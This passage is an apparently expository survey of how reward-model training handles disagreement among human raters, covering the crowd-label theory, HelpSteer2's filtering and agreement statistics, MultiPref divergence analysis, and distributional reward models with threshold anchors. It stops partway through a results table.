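Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on three sets of images. The first contains 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, each labelled by 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers reduced each photograph to 25 features and trained both kinds of model on the votes of 1 to 35 workers, repeating the procedure 100 times. Both models improved with more workers, but the model trained on every vote made significantly fewer errors, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the workers' vote shares.

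The second set, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 50 labels each. The two models hardly differed on the full set, where more than 80% of the photographs had unanimous labels and so gave both models the same training example. Cheng and colleagues then kept only the 441 photographs on which at most 90% of labellers agreed. Training on every vote was again better on these, and the majority-vote model gained less from additional labellers.

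This result limits where the theory applies in practice. In the theory, majority voting loses most when items are easy, because it discards the occasional dissenting votes, but some items are so easy that there are no dissenting votes to discard. The gain from keeping every vote should be largest on datasets where most items have a clear majority and a few dissenters.

For the third test, they replaced the people with simulated raters, using a neural network's output probabilities to generate labels for the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 and adjusting how often the raters were right. They also included Dawid–Skene and GLAD, a related method that estimates each item's difficulty as well as each rater's skill. Training on every vote had the lowest error. Dawid–Skene and GLAD did better than the majority vote, and better still when the model was trained on the probabilities they assign to each label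 instead of the single most likely label. Training on every vote was bound to do well here because the simulated raters followed the kind of model that Cheng and colleagues fitted. The two sets of human labels are better evidence, but they are small, and none of the three tests involves a reward model. The section on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 covers the same comparison with reward models.

### Wei and colleagues' rule for keeping labels separate

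Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, recommend keeping each item's labels separate instead of combining them when raters make many mistakes or when there are too few raters or labels. They assume that each item has one true class and that raters independently replace it with another at the same rate for every item.

Combining labels by majority vote reduces bias because fewer of the training labels are wrong, while keeping them separate reduces variance because there are more labels. The choice depends on how many errors voting removes. If each of three raters is wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, so voting removes almost half the errors. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35.2% of the time, so voting reduces three labels to one for very little benefit.

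Wei and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the excess error of each method. With N items, the bound for separate labels is lower if and only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - 1/\sqrt{\eta}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

In this formula, α is the reduction in the error rate from combining labels, which is 0.096 in the first example and 0.048 in the second. The "richness factor" η, which is at least 1, measures how much extra data the separate labels are worth. The bounds hold with probability 1 − δ.

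The condition is much harder to meet than the rule suggests. For 50,000 items and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.005. Three raters who are wrong 40% of the time have an α nearly ten times as large, so the bound favours combining their labels. Also, η stays at its minimum of 1 until an item has more than 25 raters, and no positive α satisfies the condition when η is 1. This part of the theory therefore favours the majority vote for the small panels the rule is supposed to cover. A second bound, on variance, favours separate labels.

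Both are worst-case bounds, so the method with the lower bound can still have the higher error. Wei and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic and real datasets support their rule, and those experiments are a better reason to follow it than the inequality is.

Their advice also appears to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that majority voting loses least when labels are noisy, because the two papers mean different things by noise. For Cheng and colleagues, a noisy dataset has many items near an even split, while for Wei and colleagues it has raters who are often wrong on any item, even an obvious one. Such a fixed error rate resembles the misclicks that a logistic curve describes badly, and in that situation both papers find that a majority vote of many fairly accurate raters is useful.

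### Scales finer than yes or no

Raters often give more than a yes or no, and simple averaging can waste this extra information. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, study how well the ratings of a few people predict the distribution of ratings in a whole population. Their goal is to estimate this distribution, whereas the two previous papers assume that there is a right answer.

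The standard method is regularised averaging. For every score y on the scale, it estimates the fraction of the population that would give y or less:

$$Q(y) = \gamma\, Q_0(y) + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\text{number of the } K \text{ raters who gave } y \text{ or less}}{K}$$

Q₀ is the typical distribution over past questions, and γ sets how far the estimate moves towards it. For each y, the method reduces every rating to whether it was above y.

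Suppose the scale runs from −5 to 5 and one rater usually scores 3 points below everybody else. If this rater gives a −1, other people's scores are probably around 2, and if the rater gives a −5, other people's scores are probably around −2. When regularised averaging estimates how many people would give 0 or less, it counts both ratings as the same vote. A method that accounts for the rater's habits could treat the −1 as a sign of general approval. With yes-or-no feedback, no method could distinguish the two cases from this rater's answers, because the rater would have said no both times.

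Kagrecha and colleagues had 39 people in Thailand use this 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they are discussing politics with older and younger relatives at holiday gatherings. They then trained a small neural network to predict the distribution of 19 people's answers from the answers of up to 20 others. To test coarser scales, they converted the same answers to 5 points and to 2.

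With two-point feedback, the network needed about 17 people to match regularised averaging with 18. With five-point feedback it needed about 10, which is 44% fewer than averaging, and with eleven-point feedback it needed 54% fewer.

They also tested a task closer to reward modelling, predicting the fraction of people whose score is positive, which corresponds to the fraction who prefer one response to another. With five-point feedback, the network needed 29% fewer people than regularised averaging, and with eleven-point feedback it needed 36% fewer. So the strength of preference that developers often discard, as Meta did for Llama 3, could help even a developer who only wants to know what fraction of people prefer each response.

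The savings in practice would be smaller, because the network must first be trained on questions that many extra people have answered. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of 10,000 items that would need 20 ratings each without the network, or 200,000 in total. With the network, each item would need 14 ratings, and 1,000 training items would need 20 more each. The total would be 160,000 ratings, or 20% fewer.

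Kagrecha and colleagues did not train a reward model, and their data come from one set of survey questions. Everyone answered every question, and each person's answers always went in the same place in the network's input, so the network could learn that person's habits. In most preference datasets, each rater sees only a small share of the items. For such datasets, they suggest giving the network information about the items and the raters, but they did not test how much of the gain would remain.

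### When raters do not share one classifier

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) note in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement as noise. Cheng and colleagues assume in their model that all disagreement is noise, and if that assumption is false, the same votes have a different meaning.

Suppose 70% of people always prefer a long response and 30% always prefer a short one. If different people, chosen at random, vote on each pair, their votes look just like those of raters who all prefer long responses but choose the short one by mistake 30% of the time. The fitted leads are therefore again 0.85 and 1.64.

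If the raters are careless but all prefer the long response, training on the majority vote overstates how predictable a single vote is, but the model still ranks the responses correctly for everyone. If the raters are divided, it shrinks the apparent minority from 30% to 16%, and with a large enough panel the minority practically disappears. Training on every vote preserves the 30%, but without a record of who cast each vote, the model still scores the long response higher for the minority too.

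The choice of raters also matters much more when disagreement comes from settled preferences than when it comes from carelessness. If five careless raters label a whole dataset, their majority is wrong on about 16% of the pairs, but these errors are scattered, and a model trained on enough pairs can still learn that people prefer long responses. If the five raters have settled preferences instead, at least three of them prefer short responses in about 16% of such panels, and the majority label then favours the short response on every pair. Collecting more pairs from those five people would make the model more certain of the wrong conclusion about the population, and only recruiting more people could correct it.

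## HelpSteer2: averaging after disagreement has been filtered out

The results so far assume that every rating counts towards the average or the vote. Developers often discard some ratings first, which changes what the average measures. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this filtering for a public NVIDIA dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Developers have trained at least four widely available reward models on it.

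### From raw ratings to the training target

About 1,000 people in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2's labels are derived from these scores.

1. Three people rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The average was 3.41 raters, so about a fifth of the samples needed the extra two.
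2. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings closest to one another.
3. If the remaining helpfulness scores for either response to a prompt still differed by more than 2 points, they dropped both responses. This removed about 10% of the samples.
4. The mean of the three ratings, rounded to a whole number, became the label.

Scale AI also reviewed every annotation and removed work by raters it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. The two companies excluded about half of all annotations. Steps 2 and 3 removed only about a fifth, so the other checks probably removed more than the published rules did. A rater who consistently disagrees with others may be careless or have a steady minority taste, like rater D in the Dawid–Skene example.

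### What happens to a divided panel

On this scale, the ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 from the first section become 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4. If they arrive in the order 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, the first three differ by up to 4 points, so two more people rate the response. The mean of all five ratings is 2.4, but the three closest are all 4, so they average 4.0 and pass the filter with no disagreement.

If the third rater had given a 0, the mean of all five ratings would have been 1.6, and the three closest ratings would all have been 0. Changing that one rating moves the mean by 0.8 points and the label by 4 points.

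The filter in step 3 can't catch such cases. When five ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, the gap between the first and third plus the gap between the third and fifth can't exceed 4 points, the length of the scale. At least one gap must be 2 points or less, so three of the ratings always fall within 2 points of each other. If Wang and colleagues chose the three closest ratings separately for each response, every response with five ratings passed, however divided its raters were. The samples they dropped presumably had fewer than five usable ratings, or failed because the same three raters had to agree about both responses.

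Averaging all the ratings also estimates a different quantity than averaging only those left after filtering. The average of all ratings gets closer to the population mean as more people rate. Suppose 80% of people would give a response a 4 and 20% would give it a 0, so the population mean is 3.2. The HelpSteer2 rule produces a 4 whenever at least three of five raters give a 4, which happens 94% of the time. The expected label is then about 3.8, as if only 6% of people would give a 0. When a panel is split between two scores, the rule is a majority vote, even though its result looks like a mean rating.

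That helps if the 0s are misreadings, but if they came from people who wanted a much shorter answer, the rule removes their preference from the label.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 2 points to balance the amount of data against its noise, and they acknowledge that annotators can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings. If annotators rate a response 2, 3 and 4, all three ratings survive, so the filter keeps mild differences of taste but can remove strong ones.

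### Why agreement rose

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between two ratings of the same response}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

If raters use the scale in the same way, kappa equals the correlation between two raters, so for unfiltered ratings it estimates single-rater reliability.

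| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After the final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 for several reasons, and the figures don't separate their effects. During collection, the companies clarified the guidelines, for example on whether ratings of coherence should consider earlier turns. But by the second stage they had also kept only the three closest ratings and removed raters who often disagreed with others.

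The further rise to 0.791 comes from selection alone, because the final filter only removed samples. The filter used only the helpfulness scores, so agreement rose most on helpfulness and correctness, which are almost the same measure in this dataset. The table shows a rise of about 0.08 on both, compared with 0.04 on coherence and only 0.01 on complexity and verbosity.

The earlier rise in agreement was large even for verbosity, at 0.19. If the closest three ratings were also chosen by helpfulness, choosing them that way would hardly have affected agreement on verbosity. Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable raters are more likely explanations, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

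Selection alone can nevertheless produce an increase of this size. For the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, which annotators scored from −3 to 3, Wang and colleagues report an initial agreement of 0.489. Keeping the three closest scores for each pair and dropping pairs with widely spread scores raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, then raised it to 0.878. No pairs were rescored, yet agreement rose by more than it did for helpfulness over the whole HelpSteer2 project.

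Clearer guidelines can remove preferences too. Under the instructions for these comparisons, annotators had to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise tied. Someone who likes long answers and someone who likes short ones would then make the same choice, so agreement would rise even if neither had become more careful.

### Agreement after selection is not reliability

Suppose five raters ignore the response and each toss a coin to choose between 0 and 4. Their ratings are unrelated, so single-rater reliability is zero. But at least three of the five ratings must be identical, so the closest three always agree perfectly and kappa for those three is 1. A second panel rating the same way would also have a kappa of 1, but its labels would be unrelated to the first panel's.

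Kappa after selection therefore measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept. It can't predict how well another panel would reproduce the labels, and using it in the Spearman–Brown formula overstates the reliability of the mean.

The effect is large in the real data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models select responses across different prompts, estimates the single-rater reliability of HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings as 0.48 using all raters and 0.78 using only the three kept for each response. With the Spearman–Brown formula, the first estimate gives a reliability of 0.73 for the mean of three raters, and the second gives 0.91.

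Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's main figure for one rater's reliability, 0.62, comes from comparing one annotator with the others. If they used the average of the others, the figure should be higher than 0.48. By the formulas in the section on reliability, a rater with a reliability of 0.48 would correlate at about 0.56 with the mean of two others and 0.61 with the mean of four. So 0.62 may be somewhat too high as an estimate for one rater, and so may their figures for the other attributes: 0.63 for correctness, 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence.

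Nearly all the responses were coherent, with a mean score of 3.64 out of 4, and the variance of the coherence labels was only about a quarter of that for helpfulness. When responses differ so little, even small disagreements make up most of the variance, so the low figure for coherence does not mean that raters often disagreed strongly about it.

Taken at face value, 0.62 means that 38% of the variance in one person's helpfulness ratings is not shared with other raters. For complexity, 69% is not shared. We don't know how much of this unshared variance is stable personal preference, because the procedure did not have anyone rate the same response twice. Two annotators also rarely rated many of the same samples, so it is hard to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual tastes.

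### Did the filtering improve the reward model?

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, separately on HelpSteer2 and on its predecessor, HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. On RewardBench, the model scored 66.1 with HelpSteer and 88.8 with HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues consider annotation quality crucial, but the datasets also differed in many other ways.

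HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks with long documents attached, while most of HelpSteer2's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. HelpSteer's responses all came from one model and averaged about 500 characters. HelpSteer2's came from several generations of NVIDIA models, another company's model and human writers, and averaged about 1,500. HelpSteer2 also revised the guidelines, and raters now scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski find that the helpfulness scores of the two responses correlate at −0.08, which may mean that raters partly scored each response relative to the other.

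The reduction in noise from averaging seems unlikely to explain most of the gain. With squared error, training on the mean of three ratings is equivalent to training on the three ratings separately, as the section on reliability showed. HelpSteer2's labels come from about 64,000 ratings, less than twice the roughly 37,000 behind HelpSteer's.

The scores by category also suggest other causes. On easy chat comparisons, the model trained on HelpSteer scored slightly higher than the one trained on HelpSteer2, at 93.3 against 91.3. HelpSteer2 raised the score from 59.7 to 80.3 on hard chat comparisons, from 56.8 to 92.8 on safety, and from 54.9 to 90.7 on reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not expect the strong results on safety and reasoning, which the dataset does not specifically target. Response length is one possible explanation. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness scores was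 0.26 in HelpSteer, compared with 0.06 in HelpSteer2. A reward model that learned to favour long responses would do badly on safety tests where the right answer is a brief refusal.

An experiment in HelpSteer2-Preference gives much better evidence about filtering because it keeps the prompts, responses and guidelines the same. Wang and colleagues trained their best type of reward model on three versions of the data.

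| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Closest three ratings, wide disagreements dropped | 93.7 |
| Closest three ratings, wide disagreements included | 92.7 |
| All ratings, wide disagreements included | 92.3 |

Filtering therefore raised the score by 1.4 points, compared with the 22.7-point difference between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Even the 1.4-point gain is uncertain, because RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons give each score a standard error of roughly half a point, and because Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose which version of each model to report. The experiment also did not restore the annotations that Scale AI had already removed.

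The gain also can't show that the discarded ratings were errors. RewardBench has one correct answer for each pair of responses. If some raters sincerely prefer the other response, training on their ratings makes the model less likely to give the benchmark's answer, just as training on mistakes would. Testing whether the filter removed real preferences requires predicting the ratings of the people whose scores were discarded. NVIDIA later released the individual ratings, and the next section covers reward models trained on them.

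### HelpSteer3 and later

HelpSteer2's scores are now mainly of historical interest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which has 40,476 comparisons and covers science, programming and 13 languages besides English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, many of them specialists, contributed. HelpSteer3 was still in use in 2026, in the training of Nemotron-Cascade 2.

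By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues no longer considered it relevant for comparing them. In some of its pairs, formatting also revealed the right answer. Wang and colleagues instead used two harder benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, on which their best conventional reward models scored 82.4% and 73.7%, about 10 percentage points above earlier models.

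The filtering rules stayed the same. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for dropping pairs with wide disagreements: the task may have been "overly subjective", or annotators may have missed something important. The first is a difference in preference and the second is an error, but the rule drops the pair in either case. Wang and colleagues again calculated agreement after filtering, and they list the filtering as one reason it reached 0.890.

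HelpSteer3-Preference also suggests that the company managing the annotators can affect how strong their preferences appear. Annotators hired through Scale AI mostly judged one response clearly better than the other, while those hired through Translated for the multilingual data more often gave cautious judgments near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and the responses more alike. If training is the cause, part of the apparent difference in strength of preference comes from how annotators use the scale. A fixed 2-point threshold is then stricter for annotators who have learned to use the ends of the scale, because the same difference of opinion produces a wider gap between their scores.

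## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: reward models trained on combined and on individual labels

NVIDIA removed most of the disagreement between raters from HelpSteer2 before anyone trained a reward model on its labels. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the individual ratings, including those for the pairs NVIDIA had dropped. Starting from the same language model, they trained one reward model on the combined labels and another on every rater's label. They did the same with a second dataset, MultiPref.

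MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses, each with four judgments, two from crowdworkers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each annotator calls one response clearly or slightly better, or declares a tie. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other and treated a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a clear one.

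### How often raters diverge

Zhang and colleagues call a pair of responses diverging if its raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 are diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters clearly preferred one response while others clearly preferred the other.

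Mistakes by raters could alone produce shares like these. If each of four raters independently picks the wrong response on one pair in ten, 34% of pairs will have a split vote. With three raters, 27% will, so part of the gap between the datasets may exist because HelpSteer2 usually has fewer raters per pair.

MultiPref's annotators are either experts or crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) finds that two experts judging the same pair disagree 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators assumed that annotators of the same kind don't vary. Among the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

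Voting mistakes could produce this pattern even without a lasting difference between experts and crowdworkers. If all four people shared one view and each voted against it by mistake 18% of the time, then, leaving ties aside, two unanimous pairs would contradict each other about 9% of the time.

### What the authors saw in the diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

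| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
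| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In a typical disagreement, annotators compare two answers to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors.

The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. Nobody asked the raters to explain their choices or to judge the pairs again. The causes were inferred from the text of the responses, which can't show whether a rater misclicked or made a similar slip, so the table has no row for such errors. The last row covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some raters may have missed.

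Most pairs of responses also differ somewhat in length or format, so someone looking for a reason for a split vote will usually find one. The authors labelled only diverging pairs, so their labels don't show how often the same differences appear in pairs on which raters agreed. They agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. At these sample sizes, each percentage has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

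Still, at least some of this disagreement was probably taste. People who want a short answer about necklaces would presumably want one next week too. The table lists what the raters could have been disagreeing about, but it doesn't show how many of them would disagree again if they repeated the ratings.

### Combined and individual labels give the same accuracy

For the training comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested it on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Accuracy is how often the response the model scores higher matches an annotator's individual choice. The detection score measures how well the model distinguishes diverging pairs from the others, treating a small difference between the scores of the two responses (a small margin) as a sign of divergence. It equals the probability that a random diverging pair has a smaller margin than a random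 other pair, so 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, individual labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, individual labels | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |

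With 500 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2 percentage points, so the differences between combined and individual labels could all be due to chance. The theory of crowd labels in an earlier section predicted an advantage for training on every vote, but any advantage here is too small for this test to detect.

Training on individual labels also had little room to improve accuracy. Agreement between two annotators, measured as weighted kappa, is only 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. If we treat kappa as single-rater reliability and assume normal distributions, a model that perfectly predicted the raters' shared judgment of quality would match an individual annotator's choice 67% of the time in MultiPref and 71% in HelpSteer2. These ceilings are rough, and probably a few points too low if the test leaves out ties. But they suggest that both versions of the model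 had already learned much of what raters have in common. Without information about who is judging, a reward model can't predict individual choices much better, whichever labels it is trained on.

### Smaller margins everywhere

Training on individual labels brought the scores of the chosen and rejected responses closer together. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley–Terry model trained on combined labels gave the chosen response an average 79% chance of winning. The model trained on individual labels gave it 67%. On HelpSteer2, the figure fell from 75% to 72%. We would expect a fall, for the reasons given in the section on crowd labels.

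But the margins shrank on other pairs too. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average fell from 66% to 58%. If the margins shrink for every kind of pair, a small margin is no better a sign of disagreement than before, and the detection scores stay at 0.44 to 0.49.

A small margin is not a good sign of disagreement. The regression model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels had an average margin of 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 0.86 on ties, and 1.22 on diverging pairs. For diverging pairs with clear preferences on both sides, the average was 1.34. This makes sense if people tend to split over very different responses, such as a refusal and a full answer. Two responses that nobody can tell apart get similar scores, but two that divide people evenly may also get similar scores. Because the model gives each response only one score, the margin can't distinguish these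 cases.

Much larger reward models were no better at detecting diverging pairs on MultiPref. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had a detection score of 0.494. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model had a score of 0.400, which means its margins tended to be larger on diverging pairs than on the rest.

### A result that doesn't fit the algebra

With squared error, training on the mean of several ratings should produce the same scores as training on the individual ratings, as the section on reliability showed. But on HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators agreed, the regression model's average margin was 1.57 points with combined labels and 0.68 with individual labels.

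One explanation is that the combined labels weren't means. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as the standard way to combine labels. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues took the three closest ratings and rounded their mean, which acts like a majority vote when raters are split between two scores. The equality doesn't hold for majority votes, which exaggerate differences between responses.

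That is probably only part of the explanation. When raters are divided between two scores, a majority vote of three people can increase the expected difference between two responses by a factor of at most 1.5, and a majority vote of five by at most 1.9. The margin here was 2.3 times as large, even on pairs whose raters agreed, where voting should change the labels least.

The training runs may also have differed. If every rating is a separate example, one pass through the data takes more than three times as many steps, and the model is trained on conflicting targets for the same response. Zhang and colleagues checked each model every quarter of a pass and kept the best version, so the two versions they kept may come from different stages of learning. An early version can rank responses correctly while its scores are still close together. The paper doesn't show whether this explains the smaller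 margins, but they shouldn't be taken as evidence that the model had learned where people disagree.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues then trained two kinds of distributional reward model, which predict both a central value and a spread of ratings for each response. The first treats a rater's opinion of a response as a draw from a normal distribution.

1. The model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ².
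2. For two responses A and B, the difference between one rater's opinions of them is also normal:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

3. During training, the correlation ρ is set by the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant. Someone who finds two responses alike will presumably like or dislike both.
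4. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. Between −0.5 and 0.5 it is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference for A, and above 1.5 a clear one. The same cut-offs apply to B with the sign reversed.
5. Training brings the predicted probabilities of the five labels close to the shares of annotators who chose them.

Suppose the mean of A is half a point above that of B, and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that half the annotators will call a tie, half will slightly prefer A, and almost none will prefer B. If both are 1, it predicts that 24% will clearly prefer A, 26% will slightly prefer A, 26% will call a tie, and 24% will prefer B, with a third of that last group clearly preferring it. A single-score model could give the same margin in both cases.

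To choose a winner, the model compares the two means. To detect divergence, it computes

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

and flags pairs with low values. Zhang and colleagues chose λ on a separate set of 500 pairs.

The other model works only with HelpSteer2, because it needs a score for each response. It predicts what share of raters will give each of the five possible scores, and is trained against the observed shares. It ranks responses by expected score. A response counts as divisive if the product of the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5 is large. For the ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 from the first section, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the product is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. A normal distribution fitted to the same ratings would peak at 3.4, even though no rater gave a 3 or a 4.

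Neither model lost much accuracy compared with the Bradley–Terry model. The mean-and-variance model practically matched it, reaching 0.664 on MultiPref and 0.684 on HelpSteer2, and the five-category model reached 0.659 on HelpSteer2. Detection improved to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 with the mean-and-variance model, and to 0.648 on HelpSteer2 with the five-category model.

These scores are above chance but modest. A score of 0.648 means that the model ranks a diverging pair above a non-diverging one about two times in three. If the target pairs are those with clear preferences on both sides, each test set contains only about 55 to 75 of them, and the standard error of a detection score is about 0.04. The five-category model's lead over the mean-and-variance model could therefore be due to chance.

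No detector could come close to 1 on this test, because whether a pair counts as diverging depends partly on who rated it. If annotators disagreed only through mistakes, and mistakes were equally likely on every pair, the best possible score would be 0.5. The scores above 0.5 therefore show that disagreement depends partly on what the responses contain.

Zhang and colleagues also used the five-category model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. They read the 50 prompts that the model ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some answers complied with a request and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Eight of the 50 prompts were underspecified. In six of those eight, an answer asked for clarification, and that answer lost in five. A benchmark that always rewards one side of such a disagreement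 penalises developers who deliberately chose the other side.

### Why comparisons can't fix the scale

The variance that such a model predicts is hard to interpret, for a reason that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a paper from May 2026, sets out. Suppose the training data record only which response won. If a response has mean r and standard deviation s, the probability that A beats B is

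$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1, and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If the means are 20 and 10 and both standard deviations are 10, A still wins 76% of the time. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction, and neither does adding a constant to every mean. So no amount of comparison data can show whether a standard deviation is 1 or 10.

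Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so this factor can differ from prompt to prompt. A response about tax law could then appear more divisive than one about abortion merely because the model learned a larger scale for tax law. A single factor for the whole dataset would be fairly harmless, because the model could still rank responses by how divisive they are. When each prompt has only two responses, one vote share isn't enough to determine the difference in means and the two standard deviations.

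Graded comparisons contain more information than a record of which response won. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained uses cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5, which stay fixed when the means and standard deviations are multiplied and so set the scale of the differences. An earlier mean-and-variance model (described in the section on hidden differences between raters) learns only from which response won. In their tests, it had lower accuracy (0.533 on MultiPref and 0.574 on HelpSteer2) and lower detection scores (0.549 and 0.573). The missing scale may be one reason, though that model also treats the two responses as independent.

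### Two quality thresholds

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling* fixes the scale with a second kind of label, which it calls an anchor. Choose two levels of quality, a lower one τ₁ and a higher one τ₂, and ask of each response whether it is above each level. In effect, this sorts responses into bad, middling and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response is above the lower and the higher threshold. Under the normal model,

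$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s. These are two equations with two unknowns, and subtracting one from the other eliminates r:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 69% of people would put a response above the lower threshold and 31% would put it above the higher one, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A second response with figures of 98% and 2% also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is about 0.5. People disagree more about the first response, while nearly everyone finds the second middling.

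The training loss is the loss on vote shares plus 0.1 times the loss on threshold labels. The paper proves that the estimates of r and s converge to their true values as the amount of both kinds of data grows. The model recovers both r and s in simulations where the threshold labels actually come from the distribution of opinions.

### Results on four datasets

Preference datasets often lack quality labels for single responses, so the experiments use models to produce the threshold labels. They do this even for HelpSteer2, whose human raters scored each response. One source is a reward model from Skywork, and another is a DeepSeek language model that scores each response on six qualities, such as factual correctness and conciseness. Responses that score in the bottom quarter count as bad, and those in the top quarter count as good.

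The preference data come from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not people, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the dataset as synthetic. The experiments exclude pairs with tied votes from all four datasets, although these pairs show the most disagreement.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, for language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

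| Training data and model size | Vote shares | Majority labels | Mean and variance | Thresholds from Skywork | Thresholds from DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
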